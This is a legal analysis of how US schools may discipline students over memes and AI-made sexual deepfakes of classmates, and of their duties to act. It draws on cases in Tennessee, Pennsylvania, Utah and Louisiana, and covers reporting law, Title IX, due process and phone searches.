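A Tennessee case shows how weak a school's position can be when the only target is its own principal. In the summer of 2022, I.P., a student at Tullahoma High School, posted three edited pictures of his principal on Instagram. One showed the principal holding a box of vegetables with googly eyes, another showed him with cat ears, whiskers and a maid's outfit, and the third showed a cartoon bird hugging him. The school suspended I.P. for three days under a rule against images meant to embarrass or discredit students or staff.

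In *I.P. v. Tullahoma City Schools*, nobody claimed that the pictures had actually disrupted the school, but a federal trial judge refused to rule for either side because the two sides disagreed about what the pictures meant. I.P. said he was making fun of a man who presented himself as masculine. The principal found the cat picture sexual, and the judge thought a jury could agree with him and decide that the school had reasonably expected disruption. She had already dismissed the claims against the principal and an assistant principal as individuals, because the law had not been clear enough in August 2022 for them to be liable.

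A jury rather than a judge therefore decided the case in January 2026. It found that the district had violated the First Amendment and awarded nominal damages, a token sum, according to FIRE's *Jury finds Tennessee high school student's suspension for sharing memes violated the First Amendment* (2026). FIRE's lawyers represented I.P., but Harmon (2026) also reported the win in *Ruling upholds free-speech protections in Tenn. high schools*. A verdict gives no reasons and sets no precedent, so another jury could decide differently about similar pictures.

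A student who impersonates a teacher is in a weaker position. Education Week reported that in 2023 the Sixth Circuit, whose decisions bind Tennessee's federal trial courts, upheld a ten-day suspension for a Michigan student who had created a fake Instagram account in his teacher's name. According to Bloomberg Law, he gave two friends the password, and graphic and violent posts appeared overnight. He deleted the account during the next school day. The judges held that a student can be responsible for speech he causes or contributes to, even if friends write the worst posts.

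An Illinois case involves a much smaller audience. A student identified as C.B. sent one friend a private Snapchat message saying that another student couldn't spell in English and should "go back to wherever u came from". C.B. said she had told the friend not to share it, but the student it was about found out and reported it to the school.

Judge Franklin Valderrama first dismissed her free-speech claim, finding that the message threatened substantial disruption, but he reversed himself in March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Claim of Unconstitutional School Discipline for Snapchat Among Friends Can Go Forward* (2026) reproduces much of his order. He accepted that he had assumed disruption nobody had alleged. He also could not say, without evidence, that one message sent privately to someone other than the person it insulted amounted to serious or severe bullying. The order only lets the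 lawsuit continue, and the school may still win. But it suggests that a school should not treat a single private insult as harassment merely because the person insulted heard about it.

### Whether sexual deepfakes of minors are protected speech

All of these arguments assume that the First Amendment protects the speech. If it does not, a school has a much easier case. Parker wrote in *Leroy* that a school could punish a true threat without much analysis under *Tinker* or *Mahanoy*, because such threats have no constitutional protection. The same logic should apply to other unprotected material.

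In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect child pornography, the term US statutes use for child sexual abuse material, largely because producing it involves abusing a child. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court refused to extend that exception to computer-made images that involve no real child. A sexual deepfake of a classmate falls between these decisions because nobody abused her to make the picture, but she is real and recognisable.

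Appeals courts faced this problem before generative AI, in cases about "morphed" images that combine a real child's face with an adult's body. A repair technician found thousands of them on Clifford Mecham's computer, and Mecham admitted adding the faces of his four granddaughters, according to LexPlug's *United States v. Clifford Mecham, Jr* (2020). The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2020) upheld his conviction. It acknowledged that appeals courts disagree and joined the majority, which gives morphed child pornography no protection. *No Child Was Harmed in the Making of This Video* (2021), an article in the *Boston College Law Review*, explains that the court relied on the harm to a child's emotional health and reputation. The Second and Sixth Circuits take the same approach, and the Ninth Circuit also found such images unprotected, according to Willamette Law Online's *Shoemaker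 v. Taylor* (2013).

The Eighth Circuit has taken a different approach. In 2014 it heard the appeal of a man who had put his eleven-year-old half-sister's face on a picture of adults having sex and sent it to her Facebook page. The judges held that the image was protected speech because it did not show actual abuse, according to Midpage's *United States v. Clifford Mecham*. They still upheld his conviction because the government had a compelling interest in protecting the child and no less restrictive way to do it, according to Justia's *United States v. Anderson* (2014). For someone who distributes a sexual image of a real child, the two approaches may well produce the same result.

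These rulings do not cover every fake nude. Under federal law, child pornography must show a sexual act or a lascivious display of the genitals, so a picture of a girl standing undressed may not qualify, although state law may cover it. The exception for child pornography also applies only to images of people under 18, and some high school seniors are already 18.

Obscenity is a separate exception that does not depend on age. Material is obscene if, taken as a whole, it appeals to a prurient interest in sex, depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and lacks serious value. Nudity alone usually does not meet that test, but even drawings of invented children can, as the Eighth Circuit confirmed in a case about anime images (reproduced in Hall Approved's *United States v. Eddie Seaton*).

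People may, however, keep obscene material at home under *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969). In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit relied on that right when it upheld a trial judge's dismissal of a possession charge against Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man who had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make realistic sexual images of children. The ruling left in place the other charges, which the Illinois State Bar Association's *U.S. v. Anderegg* (2026) lists as producing and distributing the images and sending them to a child under 16. The decision should not be read as protecting a student who keeps a deepfake of a classmate, because, as the anti-child-trafficking nonprofit PACT points out, it concerned images "not depicting a particular child".

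A public school that disciplines a student for an unprotected image should not need to prove disruption to satisfy the First Amendment. It would still need a rule or statute that covers what the student did at home, and a fair way to determine whether he did it.

### Three AI examples

No court appears to have ruled yet on whether a school may discipline a student for an AI-made image. Fisher Phillips' *Court Backs School in AI Cheating Case* describes what is probably the nearest case, in which a federal judge in Massachusetts declined to clear the record of a student whose school had punished him for using AI on a class project. That case concerned schoolwork, so it gives little guidance about a picture made at home. The examples below apply existing rulings to invented facts, and no court has reached the conclusions they suggest.

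Suppose first that a boy at home sends five friends a sexual deepfake of a girl in his class. That is a smaller audience than Epple's 13 followers, but *Chen* shows that a small audience does not protect a student who targets a classmate. The picture could easily reach her through any of the five. If she then misses school or cannot face a lesson with him, the school has evidence much like Albany's. If classes carry on as normal, the school would have to rely on her right to be let alone, supported by the Ninth Circuit's reasoning about sexual harassment.

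The boy's best argument is that he sent one picture, privately, whereas Epple kept up his abuse for months. C.B.'s message in Illinois was also a single private one. But a realistic sexual image of a girl seems far more serious than a rude remark about her spelling, and any of the five friends who received it can pass it on. The Second Circuit would also look at the school's reasons. An official should record how the picture affected the girl and what she needs protection from, because calling it "inappropriate" would repeat Livingston Manor's mistake. The school would probably win in either circuit, especially if the image is unprotected. Its case against each of the five friends would depend on what that friend did. One who only opened the message resembles the Albany followers whose suspensions the judge threw out, while one who forwarded it or encouraged the boy looks more like Chen.

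In the second example, a student uses AI to make a video of the principal dancing in a chicken costume and posts it publicly from home. The audience is larger and the target is easy to identify, but students are entitled to mock him as a school official. People laughing at the video in the corridors would fall well short of substantial disruption. I.P. won his case over pictures that were about as disrespectful. The principal's embarrassment would not be enough, nor would complaints from parents who found the video offensive.

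A realistic fake could change the answer. If the student clones the principal's voice to announce that the school will close, families may believe it and keep their children home. Parker's objection to counting listeners' reactions is weaker here, because the listeners are acting on a false message rather than objecting to an opinion. The Michigan impersonation case would also help the school. A sexual deepfake of the principal would be hard to defend as parody too. But because he is an adult, the school could not use the rulings on morphed images of children and would have to rely on obscenity, harassment or disruption.

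The third student makes a sexual deepfake of a classmate and shows it to nobody. Months later, a friend happens to see it on the student's phone and tells a teacher. Nothing had reached the school until then, and the girl does not know about the image. Epple's account was likely to be discovered because 13 people could open it, whereas this boy gave nobody access. He could argue with some force that he had not foreseen any effect on her, and under Pérez's test the school would struggle to show that he was reckless.

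He might still have no constitutional right to the picture. The Fifth Circuit upheld Mecham's conviction even though the images were on his own computer. If this student's image is explicit enough, the police may have a stronger case against him than the school does. The school could report him and keep the two students apart without proving disruption. Suspending him would be riskier, because any disruption might begin only when the school tells the girl what he made. She may well have a right to know, but he could then argue, as Leroy did, that the school is punishing him for the consequences of someone else's decision.

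## Lancaster Country Day School and the duty to act

Families at Lancaster Country Day School, a private school in Pennsylvania, are suing the school because, they say, it did too little after learning in November 2023 that a boy was making fake nudes of his classmates. They say he and a friend continued for another six months. In *Mahanoy*, *Chen* and *Leroy*, by contrast, students sued because their schools had punished them for things they did outside school. The First Amendment limits on public schools do not apply to private ones, so the Constitution did not stop Lancaster from disciplining the boys. The lawsuit is about whether the law required the school to act.

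### A tip in November, a police report in May

Both boys were 14 at the time. *Two private school boys get probation for using AI* (Scolforo, 2026) reports that they took girls' pictures from yearbooks, Instagram, TikTok and FaceTime chats and merged them with images of adults who were naked or having sex. They shared the results with each other on Discord, a chat platform. In November 2023 one of them sent an image to a different chat room of other students at the school. The county district attorney's office thought he had done it by mistake, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Two Lancaster students were charged with 59 counts of sexual abuse* (2024).

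Somebody then contacted Safe2Say Something, an anonymous tip line for school safety. The state Attorney General's office runs it and passes tips to the police or the school. A spokesman confirmed to Fortune (2024) that staff had passed this tip on. The school received it but did not call the police.

The two sides disagree about what the school did instead. According to Bot Mutiny's *Lancaster Country Day School Sued Over AI Deepfake Images of Students* (2026), the families' complaint alleges that the school did little more than ask the accused boy, who denied it. It alleges that staff interviewed no other students, looked at no devices and told no parents of possible victims. The school says it investigated and sent its findings to the Attorney General's office in December 2023.

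In May 2024 a mother picked her daughter up from school and found her crying. "Mom, there's naked pictures of me at school," the girl said. Her mother told the principal that she would contact the police if the school would not. According to the complaint, a parent made the first police report on 29 May.

Police eventually found 347 images and videos. The district attorney counted 60 victims, of whom 48 were students at the school and one was over 18.

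The school community reacted most strongly that autumn. Most of the high-school students walked out of class on 8 November. Government Technology's *Parents to Sue Pennsylvania School District Over Deepfakes* reported that parents were preparing a first lawsuit over what they called a lack of leadership. The head of school and the board president resigned the day after the parents filed it. In December the district attorney, Heather Adams, charged the two boys and said she would not charge the school.

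### What the juvenile court decided

In March 2026 both boys, by then 16, admitted 59 felony counts of sexual abuse of children, along with conspiracy and a misdemeanour. Judge Leonard Brown adjudicated them delinquent, which is the juvenile equivalent of a conviction, although the complaint says that they "pleaded guilty". He set the consequences on 25 March. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *2 Teens in Lancaster Co. Juvenile Court Ordered to Serve Probation* lists six months' probation, 60 hours of community service, a ban on contacting the victims and $12,000 towards the victims' counselling. If each boy pays the full $12,000, that is about $400 for each of the 59 girls.

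Brown opened the hearing to the public, and more than 100 students and parents came. Girls described having to pick out their own faces in pornographic pictures for detectives. One said all her friends had changed schools. Another said one of the boys had comforted girls who confided in him, before anyone knew he was involved. Brown remarked that adults would probably have gone to state prison for the same conduct, and that neither boy had apologised. If the boys stay out of trouble, the court can expunge the case after two years.

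The boys' admissions establish only what the boys did. The school was not a party to the proceedings, and no court has yet made findings about how it handled the tip.

### Why the school did not have to report

A mandated reporter is someone the law requires to report suspected child abuse to the authorities. In Pennsylvania, school employees are mandated reporters, and reports go to a state hotline called ChildLine. Many parents assumed that a tip about naked pictures of children had triggered this duty. Adams concluded that it had not, because "child-on-child harm is exempted".

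The exemption is in Pennsylvania's child protection statute (Pennsylvania General Assembly, *A. Preliminary Provisions*). The statute counts the crime of sexual abuse of children, which covers child sexual abuse material, as a form of child abuse. But under a clause added in 2013, harm done by another child is not child abuse unless that child is a "perpetrator", a term that mainly covers relatives, members of the household and people responsible for the victim's care. The clause requires staff to report six crimes even when a child commits them, but sexual abuse of children is not one of them. The six are rape, four other sexual assault offences and indecent exposure.

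A teacher who suspected an adult neighbour of making the pictures would therefore probably have had to call ChildLine, but a teacher who suspected a boy in the class did not have to. The same clause covers fights and scuffles between children, so legislators may mainly have wanted to keep playground incidents out of the child-abuse system. All six crimes involve physical contact or exposure, and in 2013 it would have been hard to foresee that a 14-year-old could sexually exploit dozens of classmates without going near them.

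The exemption meant the school had no duty to report, but it could still have called the police in November 2023. Adams described its failure to do so as lawful, though she did not call it sensible. She urged legislators to extend the reporting law to AI-made images.

A case in Bucks County, also in Pennsylvania, suggests how calling the police early can help. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Radnor and Council Rock students made AI deepfakes of classmates* (2026) reports that boys told a middle-school principal in March 2025 about fake nudes of girls there. Parents say the principal met the accused boy and his father, and that the school did not contact police until five days later. Police then used a subpoena, which a school cannot issue, to obtain images from Snapchat, and parents say the data revealed that a second boy was involved. The parents fear that the five-day delay gave the two boys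 time to delete evidence.

Prompt reporting does not guarantee that investigators will find out what happened, though. At Radnor High School, near Philadelphia, administrators say they contacted police and child welfare authorities on the day they spoke with the families. The boy had already deleted the app. According to the parents, police did not subpoena the company behind it, so nobody could establish what he had made.

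### What Pennsylvania has changed

In 2024 Pennsylvania classified explicit AI-generated images of minors as child sexual abuse material. A 2025 law made it a felony to use AI fakes, including cloned voices, to defraud or injure people (Commonwealth of Pennsylvania, *Governor Shapiro Signs New Digital Forgery Law*). These laws made it easier to prosecute people who make fakes but did not remove the reporting exemption.

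Governor Josh Shapiro signed House Bill 2474 in late October 2026 to close that gap. According to Altoona Mirror's *Pennsylvania law expands protections against AI abuse, hazing* (2026), the law requires mandated reporters to tell ChildLine about any child sexual abuse material they learn of, even if a minor produced it. The state's Department of Human Services must forward those reports to law enforcement. The law also makes hazing reportable. WHP 580's *New Law Tightens Reporting Rules After AI Child Porn Cases* (2026) traces the rule on AI-made images to the Lancaster case.

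As introduced, the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2474* (2026) added sexual abuse of children and the unlawful sharing of intimate images to the six crimes in the exemption clause. It also created a separate duty to report whenever a staff member has reasonable cause to suspect that such material exists. Under that wording, a teacher would have to report even without knowing who the girl is, who made the picture or whether anyone has seen it.

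The teacher also would not need to ask where it happened, because a mandated reporter only has to pass on a suspicion. By contrast, a school that wants to suspend a student for something he did on a Saturday night has to find a nexus between the conduct and the school. Reporting is therefore the simplest duty to impose for harm done with an outside AI tool, and probably the hardest for a school to excuse neglecting.

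One drawback is that, under the bill as introduced, staff might also have to report a nude photograph that a sixteen-year-old took of herself and sent to her boyfriend, since a minor made that too. The hotline would then send her name to the police. Legislators changed the bill before passing it, and the effect on students like her will depend largely on how the department and the police treat such reports. The duty does not cover cloned voices unless the recording comes with a sexual image.

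### The families' suit and the school's answer

The new law cannot help the Lancaster families, whose claims concern 2023 and 2024. They sued in federal court on 15 June 2026 (Varona, 2026, *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students*). The plaintiffs in their second amended complaint, filed on 23 November, are 13 young women and 18 parents. They are suing the school, the two boys, the boys' parents and up to ten AI companies, which they cannot yet name because they do not know which tools the boys used.

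Beyond a poor inquiry, they allege that the school discouraged students from speaking to the police and withheld a yearbook from investigators. They also allege that when parents asked why the school had not acted, an administrator told them "boys will be boys". The school has not yet answered these claims in court, and they remain untested.

The families are suing the school for negligence, negligent infliction of emotional distress and a breach of Title IX. To prove negligence, they must show that the school had a duty of care, failed to meet it and caused harm as a result. Adams's reading of the reporting law makes the duty harder to establish, because the families cannot simply point to a statute that the school broke. They can still argue that a school owes its pupils reasonable care once it knows of a danger to them. A private school is easier to sue for negligence than a public district,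 since Pennsylvania law gives public bodies broad immunity from such claims, with some exceptions.

How much harm an earlier phone call would have prevented depends on when the boys made the images. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Lancaster County teens who created AI nude images of classmates* (2026) reports that they continued until May 2024. If they made most of the images after the tip, the families can argue that a call would have spared most of the girls. An earlier call would have achieved much less if the boys had already made nearly all of the images by November 2023.

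The school asked the court in July 2026 to dismiss the case. It argues that the tip had gone through the Attorney General's office, which is itself a law enforcement agency, according to WHP 580's *School Seeks Dismissal of AI Deepfake Lawsuit* (2026). The school says that office could have investigated or told the local police but did neither, even after receiving the school's findings.

This argument is a good answer to the charge that law enforcement knew nothing, but a weaker answer to the rest of the complaint. The Attorney General's office could judge the matter only by the information it had, and if the school had spoken only to a boy who denied everything, the school's findings may have given the office a reason to drop the matter. The argument also does not explain why the school kept parents uninformed, if it did. The office is in an awkward position too, because it went on to prosecute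 the boys, and a trial would examine how it had handled the tip.

No court appears to have ruled on dismissal. An amended complaint normally replaces the one before it, so the school will probably have to make its arguments again.

### What a Title IX claim requires

The Title IX claim does not depend on the reporting law. In *Davis v. Monroe County Board of Education* (1999), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that a school can owe damages when one student sexually harasses another. LaShonda Davis was a fifth-grader in Georgia. Her mother's complaint said that a classmate spent months trying to touch her and making sexual remarks. It said that she and LaShonda told teachers and the principal, but that the school never disciplined him and took more than three months to let LaShonda change seats. LaShonda's grades fell, and her father found a suicide note.

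Justice Sandra Day O'Connor reasoned that a school may be liable for its own decision not to act on harassment it knows about, but not for the student's conduct itself. A plaintiff therefore has to prove several things about the school as well as the harassment.

Title IX applies only if the school receives federal funds. Nobody disputes this for a public district, but a private school may take no government grants. The Lancaster families point to E-Rate, a federal programme that subsidises schools' internet access, and to the Paycheck Protection Program, which lent money to employers during the pandemic. The school could contest both, because E-Rate draws mainly on charges that telecoms companies pay, and the pandemic programme stopped taking applications in May 2021, more than two years before the tip. If the court finds no federal funding for the relevant period, the Title IX claim fails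 regardless of how the school behaved.

The school must also have had actual knowledge of the harassment; it is not enough that staff should have known. The Third Circuit, whose rulings bind the court hearing this case, asks whether an appropriate official knew facts that pointed to a substantial danger to students. The families will argue that a tip about a student making nude images of classmates pointed to such a danger. The school can reply that it had only an anonymous accusation and a denial. That reply is weaker if the school knew so little because it asked only one person.

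The harassment must be so severe, pervasive and objectively offensive that it deprives the victim of access to education. O'Connor thought a single incident would rarely be enough, which could be a problem for a girl who appears in one fake image made by one boy. About 350 images of at least 59 girls look pervasive. But each plaintiff has to show that she herself lost access, and a girl who first heard about the images in May 2024 may struggle to show that they kept her from learning at school in January. Her evidence would have to come mostly from the months after she found out.

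The school's response must then amount to deliberate indifference, meaning that it was clearly unreasonable given what the school knew, not just careless or ineffective. *Davis* gives victims no right to a particular punishment for the harasser, and O'Connor warned judges not to second-guess schools' disciplinary choices. Justice Anthony Kennedy, in dissent, still feared that the accused student would sue if a school acted and the victim would sue if it did not.

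Lancaster Country Day took some action, which puts it in a better position than a school that ignored a complaint. Whether it did enough may depend on how thorough the report it sent in December 2023 was. Indifference would be hard to prove if the report was careful and based on several interviews, but a short note recording the boy's denial would help the families. Some appeals courts, including the Sixth Circuit, require a plaintiff to show further harassment after the school found out, and prosecutors have said that the boys went on making images.

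### Images made elsewhere and felt at school

The last requirement in *Davis* is the hardest to meet when the harasser uses an outside AI tool. The school must have had "substantial control over both the harasser and the context" of the harassment. Lancaster had control over the harassers, since both boys were enrolled and a private school can set conditions for staying. Control over the context is much harder to show, because the boys traded images on Discord and prosecutors have not said that the boys made any at school. LaShonda Davis's classmate, by contrast, had harassed her mostly in the classroom.

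A Title IX claim can arise from conduct outside a school building. In 2025, a federal court in Pennsylvania refused to dismiss a claim over repeated assaults on a five-year-old on a school bus, according to Education Law Report (2025). But a school does not control a private chat server the way it controls its buses.

Courts have dealt with this partly by looking at what happens afterwards. In *Doe v. East Haven Board of Education* (2006), two students had raped a 14-year-old girl away from school, and other students then abused her at school for reporting it. The Second Circuit upheld a jury's verdict against the district for responding slowly to the later abuse, which took place where the district had control. In *Feminist Majority Foundation v. Hurley* (2018), a case about threats on an anonymous app, the Fourth Circuit found that a university could have enough control over the context,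 partly because students had sent some of the messages over its network.

A girl whose classmates made a deepfake of her at home could use the same approach. She would base her claim on things the school controls: students showing the picture around at lunch, remarks in the corridor, and having to sit beside the boy who made it.

It is less clear whether her distress alone would be enough. In Radnor, a mother told the Inquirer that officials "kept saying, 'This is off campus'", while her daughter "could not walk around without crying and feeling ashamed". Both can be true, but if distress felt at school always supplied the context, the requirement would mean very little, since students feel the effects of any serious harm at school. A court will probably look for something that happened there. The mother also said that everyone was staring at her daughter the next morning and that all the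 students knew, which gives a plaintiff a stronger argument than private distress does.

The Lancaster families have some evidence of this kind. One image reached a chat room full of students, and a girl learned about the pictures at school. But if the images hardly circulated at school between the tip and May 2024, the school can argue that it had no harassment under its control to stop during those months. The families would then have to argue that the boys' continuing access to classmates and their photographs was itself a danger the school could have reduced.

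### The regulations now in force

The Education Department's Title IX regulations govern how schools must handle complaints to keep their federal funds, but families who sue for damages still have to satisfy *Davis*. In 2024 the department issued rules that would have required schools to address a hostile environment in their programmes even if some of the conduct behind it had happened elsewhere. A federal court in Kentucky struck them down in January 2025, and the department went back to its 2020 regulations.

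The 2020 regulations build the *Davis* control requirement into the definition of a school's programme. If a formal complaint concerns conduct outside that programme, the school must dismiss it as a Title IX matter, but may still act under its own code of conduct. The regulations are stricter than *Davis* in one respect. A report to any employee of a primary or secondary school counts as notice, and the school must then offer the victim supportive measures, such as counselling or a changed timetable, whether or not she files a complaint.

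Radnor parents said their district told them to file complaints when it should have opened a Title IX investigation itself. The district had some basis for this, since the regulations generally require a formal complaint before an investigation. But its Title IX coordinator could have signed a complaint without waiting for a parent to file one. Families may not know that asking for an investigation by phone and email might not start the formal process.

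### The suit against Utah's Davis School District

Two former students of Syracuse High School in Utah sued the Davis School District in October 2026. The district has no connection with the *Davis* case, but the women's claims raise many of the same questions. The Salt Lake Tribune's *In a Utah high school, boys shared nude and fake photos* (2026) reports that one plaintiff found a private Snapchat group containing real nude pictures she had taken of herself at 14. The other reported Instagram posts that targeted her. They say that about 20 boys circulated the material, which included fakes, though the reporting does not establish that anyone made the fakes with AI.

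Actual knowledge should be easier to prove here than in Lancaster. The first plaintiff says she went to the school office in 2023 with a picture of the chat, the screen names visible in it and the names of some of the boys. A public district also cannot easily deny receiving federal money. Both women say the school never told them how it investigated, that none of the boys seemed to have been suspended or expelled, and that posts about the two of them continued for months. They allege that the principal told one of them and her parents not to "ruin these boys' lives".

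If a jury believed that, it would have strong evidence of deliberate indifference, because this would suggest that the school understood the report and chose to protect the boys from its consequences. The women would still have to connect a private Snapchat group to a context the school controlled. They also say the district broke its own written policies on cyberbullying and sexual harassment. Breaking a policy does not by itself violate Title IX, but a policy that covers cyberbullying makes it harder for a district to argue that online abuse between its students was not its responsibility.

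## Sixth Ward Middle School and the risks of wrong or excessive discipline

The families in Pennsylvania and Utah say their schools did too little. A family in Lafourche Parish, Louisiana, says Sixth Ward Middle School also did too little, and that the school district punished a victim. Their 13-year-old daughter appeared in AI-generated nude images. She asked for help at school, hit a boy on the bus home that afternoon and was expelled.

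### What happened on 26 August 2025

Hollingsworth and Brook (2025), in *13-year-old girl attacked a boy*, describe the day partly from a recording of the girl's disciplinary hearing. At about 7 a.m. she went with two friends to the guidance counsellor to support them, not yet knowing that there were images of her too. None of the girls had seen the images. Boys at school had told them about the images, and on that basis the girls accused a classmate and two students from other schools of making them and spreading them on Snapchat and possibly TikTok.

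The principal, Danielle Coriell, said no student took responsibility. A sheriff's deputy assigned to the school searched social media and found nothing, which is unsurprising because Snapchat deletes messages seconds after someone views them. More girls came forward during the day. The 13-year-old went back to the counsellor in the afternoon and asked to phone her father, but she says staff refused. She texted her sister, "It's not getting handled."

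Coriell checked again at 2 o'clock, and there were still no pictures. Fifteen minutes later the girl got on the bus. She says a boy there had fake nudes of her friends on his phone, and a photograph taken on the bus supports her account. She slapped him, hit him again and asked why she was the only one doing this. Two classmates then hit him, and she climbed over a seat and punched and stomped on him.

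Superintendent Jarod Martin later said that video from the bus showed at least half a dozen students circulating the images. News Talk 96.5 KPEL reported that officials had not confirmed that the boy she hit was the first to show them there.

### Two accounts of the school's response

Martin and the sheriff, Craig Webre, defended the school in a joint statement, *Lafourche Parish Officials Provide Additional Information* (Lafourche Parish Sheriff's Office). They said that staff and the deputy had begun investigating immediately, interviewed several students and contacted parents, but by the end of the day had found no evidence that the images existed. Because they saw no sign of possible violence, they thought it right to resume investigating the next morning and had "no reason to consider delaying normal dismissal".

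The family's lawyers say the girl asked a teacher, the counsellor and the deputy for help. According to Louisiana Radio Network, one of the lawyers told the school board that when the girl asked to call home, staff replied, "We don't need to get parents involved right now."

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Her father remembers talking to the counsellor that morning and being led to believe that the images were only rumours. The school could have spoken to him then and still have refused her call in the afternoon. Both sides also accept that officials had found no image when the buses left, but they disagree about what the school should have done without one.

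At the hearing, the girl's lawyer asked why the school had let the accused boy ride the same bus. "Kids lie a lot," Coriell replied. She had some reason for caution, since the girls were repeating what others had told them. But the school could have kept two students apart for one bus ride without deciding who was lying. The joint statement discusses delaying dismissal for everyone but does not mention this smaller step.

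There was little doubt that the school had authority to act. Lafourche Parish Sheriff's Office's *Sheriff Webre Provides Update on Sixth Ward Middle School Investigation* (2025) records reports that boys had shared the images at school and on a school bus. A student who shows an image on the bus is under the school's supervision, wherever the image was made, so the school does not need *Mahanoy* to justify acting. It had less power over the two accused students from other schools. Its main problems were that it had no evidence and did not quickly protect the girls while it looked for some.

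A student's video of the fight appeared on Facebook, where people demanded that the school punish those involved. Officers investigating the fight obtained search warrants for phones and social media accounts, and only then found AI-generated nudes of eight girls at the school and two adults.

### The expulsion and the criminal charges

The district sent the girl to an alternative school and moved to expel her for 89 school days, a full semester. She had no previous disciplinary problems. On the day of her hearing, three weeks after the fight, detectives charged a boy with ten counts of unlawfully disseminating AI-generated images. They charged a second boy with the same offences in December. Public reports do not establish who made the images or with which tool. Webre decided not to charge the girl because of the "totality of the circumstances".

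The family's lawyer says the first boy moved to another school without being suspended or expelled, according to CBS News' *Louisiana dad speaks out after students allegedly shared "extremely explicit" deepfake*. The district says privacy law prevents it from discussing his discipline, so the lawyer's statement is the only public account.

At the alternative school, the girl skipped meals and did none of her online work for several days. Her father found her a therapist for depression and anxiety. The school board heard her appeal on 5 November. By then she had been out long enough to return on probation, but the district wanted to keep her at the alternative school for another 12 weeks because of the assignments she had missed. Martin told the board that people can be "both victims and perpetrators". The board let her return at once, on probation until 29 January, but barred her from dances,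 sports and other activities.

Reports differ on what happened to the expulsion. Louisiana Radio Network reported that the board reduced it to a suspension, while News Talk 96.5 KPEL reported that the expulsion stayed on her record. The second version seems more likely, because the family later said it would sue to have the expulsion removed, according to the broadcaster Audacy. The family announced a federal lawsuit in November 2025, but no public report of a filing has followed.

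Martin was right that a victim can also do wrong, and the girl's father told the board that she had. She kept attacking the boy after others had joined in. Even so, a semester was a severe penalty for a first offence at the end of a day when she had repeatedly asked for help. The extra 12 weeks would have been even harder to defend, because she had missed the work while excluded and unwell. Students who have been suspended are also more likely to be suspended again, although this does not prove that the first suspension caused the later ones.

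### Louisiana's new laws

The Lafourche case prompted Louisiana's Act 782, according to the law firm Phelps Dunbar. The act took effect on 1 August 2026 (Louisiana Legislature, *HB119*, 2026). It makes it a crime to possess an AI-generated nude of a recognisable person under 17, with a sentence of up to five years (Louisiana Legislature, *House Bill No. 119*, 2026). The state's juvenile code alone governs offenders under 14. Public-school principals must explain the law to students from sixth grade up in the first five days of each school year, and parents must sign a form.

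The possession offence exempts people who receive an image without wanting it, but it has no exception for a student who saves one as evidence. A student who photographed a screen on a bus today, as somebody did in Lafourche, might technically be committing a crime. Prosecutors would probably not charge that student, but a 13-year-old who has just heard the principal's talk may delete the only proof.

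A second law, Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 346* (2026), bans students and school staff from using a deepfake against a student with intent to coerce, harass or intimidate. It covers audio as well as pictures, excludes satire and parody, and sets no limit on where the conduct takes place. It could apply to a voice that a student cloned at home, although a public school would still have to respect the First Amendment. Neither law addresses Coriell's situation at 2 o'clock, with several complaints but no picture.

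### Notice and a hearing

A school in that position could also make the opposite mistake and suspend the first boy whom other students name. The main constitutional safeguard against this comes from a court case in Columbus, Ohio, where schools suspended students for up to ten days during unrest in 1971. Dwight Lopez was one of at least 76 students suspended from his school the same day after a lunchroom disturbance. He said he was an innocent bystander. Betty Crome's school suspended her after police arrested her at a demonstration at a different high school and released her without charge. Neither student had a hearing, and nobody from their schools testified in the case about why officials thought they were guilty.

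In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a public school must follow a fair procedure even for a short suspension. The school must tell the student what the accusation is and, if the student denies it, explain its evidence and listen to the student's side. This can be an informal talk minutes after the incident. If a student is dangerous or threatens to disrupt the school, officials can remove them first and hold the hearing as soon as practicable. Justice Byron White wrote that the risk of error was "not at all trivial", because school officials often act on what other people tell them.

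The risk of wrongly disciplining a student is high when a sexual deepfake is sent over a disappearing-message app. An official who has to explain the evidence may realise that it consists of four students repeating one rumour. The accused boy may also be able to point out, for example, that the account in a screenshot is not his.

An expulsion requires a hearing before an impartial decision-maker, not just a talk, according to the Gillis Long Desk Manual's *8.2 Constitutional Requirements*, a Louisiana legal guide. *A Needed Gloss To Goss*, a law review article written fifty years after *Goss v. Lopez*, argues that the minimum the Supreme Court set in that case is too vague and protects students too little, which harms Black and Brown students and students with disabilities most. Private schools do not have to meet that minimum.

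The Lafourche girl had a hearing, lawyers and an appeal, and was still expelled for a semester. Nobody disputed that she had hit the boy. *Goss* helps students who are wrongly accused, but it does little for a student who committed the offense and whose punishment is too long.

### Searching a student's phone

The girl's lawyer also asked why the deputy had not checked the accused boy's phone. The basic rule on school searches comes from *New Jersey v. T.L.O.* (1985), in which an assistant vice-principal searched the purse of a girl accused of smoking in the school toilets. He found cigarettes and rolling papers, and then marijuana.

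The US Supreme Court upheld the search. School officials do not need a warrant, but they must have reasonable grounds to suspect that a search will turn up evidence of a breach of the law or school rules. The search must also stay within what that suspicion justifies and not be too intrusive given the student's age and sex and the seriousness of the offence. According to a US Courts summary, finding the rolling papers gave the official a reason to search further.

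A phone contains far more than a purse, and a search that starts with one message can expose years of someone's private life. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of a person they have arrested. *Riley* did not concern schools, so *T.L.O.* still governs school searches, and lower courts have disagreed about how much of a phone it allows staff to search. In *J.W. v. DeSoto County School District* (2010), a federal judge in Mississippi accepted that staff could look through the photographs on a boy's phone because he had used it in class. In *G.C. v. Owensboro Public Schools* (2013), the Sixth Circuit ruled that catching a student texting in class did not justify reading his messages, even though the school knew he had used drugs and had thought about suicide.

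*Owensboro* seems the better decision. Breaking a phone rule is a reason to take the phone away, but it gives no reason to expect evidence of other misconduct on it.

At Sixth Ward, by contrast, the girls had described images that would be on a phone. Their information was second-hand, but several of them had complained and named a particular boy. That was probably enough for a school official to look at his recent pictures and Snapchat account, but not at his messages to his family or at the phone of every boy in the year. It is less certain that the deputy could have done the same. Courts often, but not always, apply the *T.L.O.* standard to officers helping school staff, and a mistake could put a later prosecution at risk.

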